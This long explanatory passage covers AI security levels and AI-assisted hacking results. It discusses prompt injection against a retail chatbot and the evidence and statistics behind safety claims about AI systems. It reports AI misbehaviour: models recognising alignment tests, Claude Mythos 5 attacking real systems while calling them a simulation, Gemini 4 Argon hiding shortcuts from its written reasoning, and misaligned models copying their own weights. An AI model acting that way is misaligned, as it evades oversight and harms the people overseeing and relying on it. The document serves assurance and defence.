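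RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) make the second claim more precise by specifying the kind of attacker the developer can probably stop at each level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a later draft of requirements for the top level, and the examples in the last row of the table come from it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
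|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
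| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, two people present in sensitive areas |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. To assign measures to levels, RAND's team interviewed 32 experts and rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence went into the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack. For instance, if amateurs scored 1 for finding unknown software flaws and professionals scored 2, defences against such flaws would start at SL2. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

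The hardware limit at SL4 works because model weights are large. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the only outgoing connection can physically carry no more than 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights through it would take about 230 days, even for an attacker who controls every computer inside. An assessor can measure that limit in minutes. The limit also burdens developers, who may want to spread training across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their version, which sends larger transfers by encrypted physical media, might make such training infeasible.

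Higher security levels are harder to verify. An assessor can hire testers as skilled as many criminal gangs. But at SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars, and nobody can stage a test like that. The assessor can only check the individual measures and judge the reasoning for why they would stop such an attacker.

RAND's levels also don't cover everything a rival might want. Someone can pass on knowledge of how to train better models in a short conversation, and no limit on outgoing data will prevent that. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels for protecting such knowledge and lists 44 ways of stealing it.

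### How far have developers got?

There is little public evidence about which level any developer has reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that these levels aren't publicly stated anywhere. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, but expects this to become less common. A developer that allows it falls short of RAND's SL2, which permits weights only on servers.

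Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading developers. The group wants these developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The group's draft standard mainly covers work that has to begin years ahead, such as buildings and chips. Current AI chips fall short of it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the computer's main processor for some of their memory protection, and commercial security designs aren't meant to resist someone with physical access to the chip.

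*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms can't provide SL5 by themselves, because it requires secure government sites and counterintelligence help. Firms also lack the incentive, since each extra layer costs more while the benefit to national security goes mostly to the public. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from RAND's lead researcher, calls for a national programme. Thiergart and colleagues, however, list as an open question whether private vetting of staff could suffice. If it can't, a standard that simply required SL5 would ask developers for something only a government could supply.

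Their draft also treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider that might try to sabotage research or copy its own weights out. Many of the same defences apply, but the first version contains none designed specifically for that threat.

### The attacker has changed

RAND based its scores on what attackers could do in 2024, and warned that some might change substantially. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results that give good reason to revisit those scores. It had tested three OpenAI models on a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to break into by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range, Zero Energy, as the institute's hardest to date. The designers didn't plant a way in, although they had done so on an earlier range.

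Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this on its ranges before. No model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's small and weakly defended network, until April.

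The test had important limits. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid detection. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, but no login details. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users. However, AISI regards the result as a minimum, because the models can probably do more than this range required.

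AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't get the same help. But a thief would run stolen weights without the developer's external safeguards too. The test therefore fairly indicates what someone could gain by stealing this model, and is a reason to protect its weights better.

The results also matter for the levels. RAND's definitions still work, but an amateur with a capable model can attempt more. If AI raised the amateurs' score for finding unknown flaws from 1 to 2, RAND's method would move the defences against those flaws down to SL1. A developer that kept the same measures it had in 2024 could then fall short of a level it once met. A standard should therefore state which AI tools it assumes the attacker has.

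Attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of stealing weights. These models were about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A long test run cost $1.19 with one open-weight model, against about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the most recent jumps. Still, protecting a closed model's weights may delay free access to similar abilities by months rather than years.

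In September, the number of software patches had reached a record, but attacks had not yet risen comparably. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, so the best response for the hospital and the retailer is probably to apply ordinary security standards faster and more thoroughly. A rule that allows a month to install an urgent update looks much weaker when an attacker can easily try every known flaw on the first day. Zero Energy had no human defenders, so it gives no reason to doubt the value of a team that watches the network and responds.

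### Prompt injection

Most of the threats so far have controls that work reasonably well if people apply them, but no known control fully protects against prompt injection. In a conventional program, a developer can keep commands separate from data, so that a customer's name is stored in a database and never runs as a command. A language model has no equally firm boundary. If the support chatbot reads a customer's email, it relies on its training to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that gets around that training.

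Developers can train models to resist hostile content and add filters that look for suspicious text. These measures help, but if a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker can also learn from failures. Thiergart and colleagues say that detecting hostile content robustly is an open research problem, and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Their draft requires developers to hold outside data in an isolated area until it has passed automated checks and a human review. Human review may be practical for training data, but a retailer can't have staff read every customer's message before its chatbot processes it.

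A standard can limit the damage from a successful attack. ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that someone assess the risk of granting them. For the chatbot, the order database could accept requests only about the customer who is logged in. A chatbot that follows an attacker's instructions then still couldn't fetch anyone else's address. Refunds above a set amount could require an employee's approval.

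These limits are also much easier to test than the model's resistance to attack. The tester can assume that an attack has worked, replace the chatbot's output with the most harmful requests it could make, and check whether the surrounding software blocks them. Two testers with the same list of requests should get the same result, because the test doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Red teaming can then add evidence about how often attacks on the model succeed.

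Some risk will remain, so ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell users. Before deciding whether to connect the chatbot to its refund system, the retailer would learn that hidden instructions can mislead the chatbot. ETSI also requires operators to log what the system and its users do, which helps investigators after an incident.

Tight permissions suit a chatbot with three or four jobs but are much harder to apply to a frontier agent, which is useful largely because it can read anything, run code and work across many accounts. ETSI lets operators choose their controls partly by cost and "corporate risk tolerance", yet much of the harm from a misled agent could fall on customers who never agreed to that tolerance. A stricter standard could require the operator to record which untrusted material the agent reads, which accounts it can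 use at the same time, and which manager accepted the combination.

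## What kinds of evidence could a developer be asked for?

A record that a manager accepted an agent's permissions is evidence only that somebody looked at the combination of permissions and agreed to it. Buyers usually want evidence for bigger claims. Suppose the firm that built the retailer's support chatbot promises that the chatbot never shows one customer another customer's data. Before asking for proof, the retailer should settle what the promise means. "Data" might mean only addresses and orders, or also past conversations. "Never" might cover only ordinary use, or also a customer who tries to trick the chatbot. The discussion below assumes the broader meaning of both words.

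Frontier developers seldom make claims this definite. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, so talk of auditing them may be premature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that verification has little value if a company claims only to have thought about safety before release, and calls for auditors to also assess companies against outside standards.

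### Forms of access

How much an assessor can find out depends on what the developer lets them see. With black-box access, the assessor sends inputs to the system and reads its outputs, much as a customer would.

Grey-box access adds some of the internals and logs, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose the chatbot has a one-in-10,000 chance of completing a certain sentence with a real customer's address. A black-box tester would need about 10,000 attempts to see this once. A tester who knows the address and can read the probabilities can calculate that chance from a single attempt.

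White-box access gives an assessor the model's weights and everything the model computes as it runs, and in its fullest form, the training records too. The assessor can then retrain the model, or calculate which change to an input is most likely to cause a leak instead of guessing at wordings.

Organisational access means access to people and paperwork, including staff interviews, minutes, incident reports and records of who approved a release.

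Researchers define these access levels differently. Brundage and colleagues count a model's written reasoning as grey-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sometimes count it as black-box. A test report should therefore list exactly what the testers received. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) concludes that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing this.

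*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is still the minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. An assessor who only reads documents and interviews staff could learn a lot about the chatbot firm without seeing the chatbot answer a question.

Deeper access also creates more risk and work for the developer. As Charnock and colleagues explain, an evaluator can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Developers can reduce these risks with temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, but these take staff time.

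Two assessments of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, show how much organisational access can vary. For one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. For the other assessment, published that November, METR had eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen staff interviews, and internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

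The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers now have METR's word as well as Anthropic's, which is a real improvement, but they still can't examine most of that evidence.

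### Eight kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Error it can miss | Access needed | How easily the developer can shape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | A named person answers for the claim | Honest mistakes, and lies | None | Very easily, since the developer writes it |
| Technical documentation | The developer designed the system in a certain way | Differences between the design and the running system | Organisational | Easily, through selection and wording |
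| Management-system audit | The organisation has suitable procedures and follows them | A faulty product from a well-run company | Organisational | Somewhat, by choosing the auditor and the scope |
| Performance tests | The system fails at a certain rate under stated conditions | Failures under other conditions | Black-box | Easily, if the developer runs them |
| Red teaming | An attack works, or certain testers failed to find one | Attacks that nobody tried | Black-box at least | Somewhat, through the rules and hours |
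| Outside reproduction | The developer ran its tests as described | Flaws in the tests themselves | Black-box, plus the test materials | With difficulty, if the assessor picks the tests |
| Evidence from design | A certain failure can't happen if stated assumptions hold | Failures that break the assumptions | Source code and settings; white-box for model internals | With difficulty, except in choosing what it covers |
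| Records from operation | Certain things did or didn't happen in real use | Anything that nobody recorded | Logs and complaints | Easily, unless outsiders can read the logs directly |

### Statements and documents

The chatbot firm's director could sign a statement that the chatbot keeps customers' data separate. The director may sincerely believe this and be wrong, so the signature mainly establishes who is responsible for a leak. Such a statement can still carry some weight, as with the EU's CE mark, an example given by Brundage and colleagues. Many manufacturers may declare conformity themselves, but they must base the declaration on tests, keep the technical file and accept legal responsibility if the product turns out to be unsafe. For some questions, such as whether the firm has ever trained a model on customers' conversations, a signed statement may be the only evidence a small retailer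 can get.

Technical documentation lets the retailer examine how the chatbot is designed. A diagram might show every order lookup passing through a login check, and a careful reader might notice that the chatbot also stores recent replies where all conversations can reach them. But the diagram would look the same if an engineer had switched the check off during a breakdown and forgotten to switch it back on.

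The developer also chooses how to word what it publishes. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document contained more doubt, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR had read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out most of the doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

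### Why a management-system certificate doesn't show that a product is safe

An auditor of the chatbot firm's management system would check that the firm has a policy on customer data, trains its staff in it and reviews incidents. If the audit goes well, the firm gets a certificate, though the auditor may never have sent a message to any of its chatbots. If the firm sells two chatbots and one of them leaks data, the certificate can't help a buyer tell them apart, because both come from the same certified company.

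The certificate does make the firm more likely to notice a leak and fix it, so it is still worth having.

The technology news site TechInformed reports that LiteLLM, a software company whose product connects developers to more than 100 AI models, described itself as certified to ISO/IEC 27001 and to SOC 2 Type 2, an accountants' examination of security controls. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of its software package were available on a public library for about 40 minutes. They collected passwords and cloud access keys from computers that installed them. LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised security scanner in its own release process.

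The quality of LiteLLM's certification is in dispute. Delve, the compliance company that reportedly handled it, was already responding to an anonymous post about its practices. Delve denied issuing fake reports and said that independent auditors write the final ones. The audits may have been weak, or competent auditors might also have missed the problem. Either way, the certificates did not protect developers who installed the package during those 40 minutes.

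### Tests, attacks and repetition

To test whether the chatbot leaks customers' addresses, the firm could create 200 fictional customers, each with an invented address that appears nowhere else. Testers would chat as one customer while a program searched the replies for the other 199 addresses. Any match would be a definite leak. If none appeared, the firm would have evidence that leaks are uncommon in conversations like these, and a larger number of conversations would support a lower estimate of how often they happen.

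Testers might run one conversation at a time, so the test could easily miss a fault that mixes up two customers only when they write at the same moment. The firm could also get a better result by asking easy questions or running the test five times and reporting the best run.

Red teamers would try harder to cause a leak. One might pose as another customer's husband, and another might hide instructions in a delivery note that the chatbot will read. A single leaked address would refute the claim, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, the system may be capable of worse than anything the testers find. The firm can influence the outcome by banning certain techniques or limiting the number of messages. The time allowed also affects what testers can find. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups, Apollo Research and AISI, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

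An outside assessor can also rerun a sample of the firm's own tests. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch cherry-picked results and tests the firm didn't carry out as described. It won't catch a flaw in the test itself. For example, if the firm never tested what happens when two customers write at once, the assessor's rerun won't test it either.

To rerun an evaluation properly, the assessor needs the original conversations, the scoring rules, the settings and the same version of the model. The same version can be hard to get because, according to Brundage and colleagues, providers have updated a model halfway through an evaluation, or substituted a weaker one without notice when their servers were busy. A different result is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the developer was dishonest.

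### Evidence from design

None of these tests can show that something will never happen, but evidence from the system's design can come close. An obvious example is the limit on the order database, which lets the chatbot look up only the logged-in customer. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C quotes a more general rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the chatbot has only Anna's permissions while it is talking to her.

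The access check that enforces this is a short piece of ordinary code. Engineers could use formal verification, which the UK government lists among its assurance techniques, to prove mathematically that the check releases only the logged-in customer's records. Nobody can prove anything comparable about what a large language model will write.

The proof assumes that the person logged in as Anna is Anna, that every record has the right owner, and that customer data can reach the chatbot only through the check. If the firm trained the model on old conversations, an address might be in the weights, where the check has no effect. Anna's own order might also contain a courier's note naming the neighbour who took in her parcel. The firm can hardly fake a proof that others can verify, but it can leave out awkward routes by which data could reach the chatbot.

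With white-box access, researchers could look for memorised addresses inside the model. No current method reliably finds all of them, so a search that finds nothing is only weak support for the claim.

### Records from operation

Once the chatbot is in use, the retailer can search its logs for replies that contain details of anyone other than the logged-in customer. Unlike the earlier tests, this search covers what real customers did, including when several wrote at the same moment. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output and its requests to other software. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed requests may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

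A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence than clean logs. A customer who sees a stranger's address may close the window without reporting it, and the stranger never finds out. But the firm decides what to log, how long to keep it and what to call an incident, so the retailer should ask to read the logs directly. Anyone who reads them sees customers' data, so the retailer has to restrict and record that access too. Complaints and logs also reveal a leak only after it has happened, so they can't protect the first person whose address leaks.

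### A self-certified emotion recognition system

In January 2026, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald described in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* how they put an AI system through a structured assessment themselves. The system was part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes in response to the emotion a webcam detects in the viewer's face. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so they rebuilt the model from its published description.

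They assessed it with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue is a long questionnaire that covers six aspects of trustworthiness, but they had time to examine only two, reliability and fairness.

The rebuilt model chose the right emotion out of four in 53.88% of cases. The original documentation had described performance mainly in terms of accuracy. The researchers found that the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when assigning equal probability to each emotion would give 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread probability across the four emotions, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39. The data also had no labels for age, sex or race, so nobody could have assessed fairness.

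The researchers built a larger model, added a third set of images and labelled the faces by group. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above the minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 78.7%. The accuracy gap between men and women was 3.56 percentage points, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 points. Autischer and colleagues judged both gaps acceptable and concluded that the new model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

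The art installation's AI system passed its assessment even though its accuracy for people over 70 was only 45.61%. The researchers couldn't find more training images of older people, who weren't the installation's main audience. They say the problem would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses. This is reasonable for an art installation, but a buyer who sees only the word "passed" could be badly misled.

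The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so part of the improvement in accuracy may be due to easier pictures. If the new confidence and accuracy figures cover the same images, the model is now overconfident by about ten points. The old model gave low confidence scores to answers that were often right. An assessor should probably worry more about the new model, since people may rely on a confident wrong answer.

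The study is good evidence that testing can reveal faults that don't appear in documents, and that a structured questionnaire can prompt developers to look for them. It couldn't show that an outside assessor would have reached the same verdict, because the researchers were judging their own work. It also provides no evidence about the four aspects they left out, which include security and data protection. The rebuilt model may behave differently from the one that visitors to RIOT encountered. The result had no legal force, since the Fraunhofer catalogue isn't a harmonised standard and completing it isn't the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires.

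### Four tests for any piece of evidence

Suppose that in December the chatbot firm sends the retailer a red-teaming report from March in which the testers found no serious problems. The retailer can ask four questions about the report.

**Is it relevant to the claim?** If the testers spent the week trying to make the chatbot swear, their report has no bearing on customers' data, however skilled they were. Relevance comes first because irrelevant evidence can't support the claim, even if it passes the other three tests.

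The retailer should ask who produced the evidence, who paid them, and who could have stopped them publishing. Outside testers aren't always free to write what they like. In a pilot with four leading developers, METR let each company withdraw silently before it approved the use of its private information. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also says METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. A report from the developer's own staff can still be useful, especially if it includes bad news.

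To reproduce a developer's test results, another team would need the attacks, the settings and the rules for counting a success. The developer may have good reason to leave working attacks out of a public report, but it can show them to an assessor in confidence.

**Does it describe the system now in use?** The firm may have changed the underlying model in June. It may also be wrong about its own safeguards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers. Even an honest description of that safeguard written during those months would have been inaccurate. The retailer can't inspect a model that runs on someone else's servers, but Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial check. The assessor records statistical patterns in the audited model's answers and later compares them with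 those of the model customers are using. If the patterns no longer match, the firm has to explain what changed.

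## How much can testing show?

Even relevant, independent, reproducible and current evidence can support only a modest claim if there is too little of it. Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations with the retailer's chatbot, all typical of real customers, and no address leaks. They can work out how often the chatbot might leak addresses and still pass this test, but they can't conclude that it never leaks them.

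Let p be the chance that a single conversation leaks an address. If conversations are independent, the chance that none of n conversations leaks an address is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%, so the largest value they keep satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on p after n conversations without a leak is about 3/n.

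If 3,000 test conversations produce no leaks, the bound is one leak per thousand conversations. With that result, the chatbot could still leak several hundred times a year if it has a million conversations a year. A single leak during the test would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and the testers would need about 4,700 conversations to support the same claim.

For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years.

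The requirement is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance of a failure in any of them would be higher.

### Ways around the limit

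Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), looked for a way to shorten reliability testing and didn't find one. Engineers often fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. One program in the study failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability that a flight-critical system needs, and the last of these would take 340,000 years to appear.

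Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers mishandle the same ones. The same caution should apply when one AI model checks another, since two models trained on much the same text probably share many blind spots.

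Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change a person's prior beliefs. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. A developer who tests for 1,000 hours and claims that the system will typically run for a million is therefore relying mostly on prior beliefs. Even if a development method has produced ten suitably reliable products out of ten, the same reasoning gives a one-in-12 chance that the next product falls short.

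According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while noting that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Most claims about AI systems are far weaker than one failure in a billion hours, and software can often run through test cases much faster than they arise in real life. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to even their very strict target takes only 1.3 years. The triage tool is closer to this case than an autopilot is, because it can rank 30,000 stored patient records in an afternoon. But someone has to establish how urgent each patient's case really was, which could take several doctors months.

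### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to show how their safety compares with that of American drivers. The American rates were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
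| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row again uses the 3/n rule. The other rows require more miles because they allow for failures, and because a small difference between two rates is hard to distinguish from luck. The last row also assumes that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

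Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the long estimates silly on a safety mailing list in December 2025, because a test fleet can have more than 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before anyone allows mass use. A fleet of 100,000 cars is already mass use, so passengers and other road users would be taking part in the test.

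Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas up to June 2026. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had 58.

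Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. The comparison still depends on awkward adjustments because human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for all injuries but not for serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research institute funded by American insurers, also supports the main claim. It covers about 50 million earlier driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes. The study relied on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

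Waymo's headline figures count deaths together with serious injuries, and three crashes are too few to divide further. At the national human rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, the 3/n upper bound on their death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's human benchmark leaves motorways out. Waymo's cars probably do kill fewer people, since serious and fatal crashes have much in common, but the mileage doesn't yet show this directly.

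The record also reflects the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Results for a single city can also be unreliable. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small. Waymo decides by other means whether a new version of the software is ready, and uses the mileage to check that judgement after release.

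### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Waymo's miles at least come from real journeys. Most tests of AI systems aren't drawn from real use, and the 3/n bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of the situations in which the system will be used.

Suppose 1% of the hospital's patients arrive with records from an ambulance computer, in a format that makes the triage tool misrank half of them. This fault alone gives a failure rate of one in 200. The developer tested the tool on 3,000 records from another hospital, which receives no records in that format, and every ranking was correct. The bound of one in 1,000 was calculated correctly from those results, but it is a fifth of the true rate at this hospital.

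Trials can also be less independent than they look. If testers produce 3,000 conversations by rewording the same 30, they may learn little more than they would from the original 30. Thirty trials without a failure only support an upper bound of one in ten on the failure rate.

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If one message in ten million would trick the chatbot into revealing an address, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly and make the chatbot fail almost every time.

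Updates also weaken the evidence from testing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be, and that only a long run without failures restores full confidence. Strictly speaking, n goes back to zero after any repair or retraining, although the old results are still a reasonable guide if the change was small. The same problem affects Waymo's record, because the company has changed its software while accumulating the miles.

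### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Even a large and careful benchmark can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A harmlessness benchmark has poor construct validity if a model can score well by recognising rude words.

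*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. About half aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition. And 27% used convenience samples, which consist of material that was easy to get, such as questions from existing exams.

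Leaving out these statistics can mislead buyers. On a benchmark with 200 questions, the gap between a model that scores 90% and one that scores 87% could easily be due to chance. A buyer who pays more for the first model on this evidence may not be getting a better one.

Unclear definitions are a worse problem, because adding questions doesn't fix them. If a model gives acceptable answers to all 3,000 questions on a harmlessness benchmark, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 questions of that kind. But a larger number of questions can't show whether they have much to do with harm. The review covers published research benchmarks, so the private tests that developers run before a release may be better or worse. An assessor should ask for a definition of what a test measures before looking at the score.

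### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a metal press, some AI models now notice signs that they are being tested. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one such evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

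The model may have behaved well because it suspected a test, or it may have behaved well regardless, and the test can't distinguish between the two. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test and sometimes doesn't otherwise. If it is suspicious in 96% of 3,000 trials, only the other 120 show how it acts when it believes nobody is checking, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to one in 40. Even that may be too low, since a model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

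Nobody knows how close real models are to the worst case, so an assessor can't simply apply this discount. But a clean result should count for less when the model often suspected it was being tested, and a developer that reports the result should also report those suspicions. Bad behaviour in a test can also mislead. In the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing its surroundings as a simulation, so a model that believes it is in a test won't necessarily be cautious.

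Testers learn whether a model suspects it is being tested mainly from the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, but training can make that reasoning less revealing. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

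Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. Google cites the episode as a reason it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This was a single training run, and other models may respond differently to such a penalty. Still, it suggests that reasoning that shows no bad intentions is weak evidence if training has rewarded the model for producing it. An assessor needs to know whether the developer put any such pressure on the reasoning, and should give more weight to records of what the model did. Similarly, a developer that trained a model to stop mentioning its suspicion of being tested would get a figure lower than 96%, but the test results would be weaker evidence.

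### What testing can still do

These limits apply to claims that a system is safe. Showing that one is unsafe takes much less evidence, since a single leaked address refutes the chatbot firm's promise, however unrepresentative the conversation was.

Tests can also show that a model can do something dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, this supports a success rate of at least 78% on that network. Although a model that suspects it is being tested might hide an ability, it can't fake a successful break-in.

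Testing supports a safety claim best when combined with other evidence. Suppose tests show that the chatbot requests the wrong customer's record in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and that a separate check lets through fewer than one in 1,000 wrong requests. If the two fail independently, an address leaks in fewer than about one conversation in a million. Showing that directly would take 3 million conversations without a leak, whereas testing the chatbot and the check separately takes about 6,000 trials. However, they may not fail independently, since a fault in the customer database could cause both to fail. Someone has to examine the design for such shared causes, because 6,000 trials are unlikely to reveal them.

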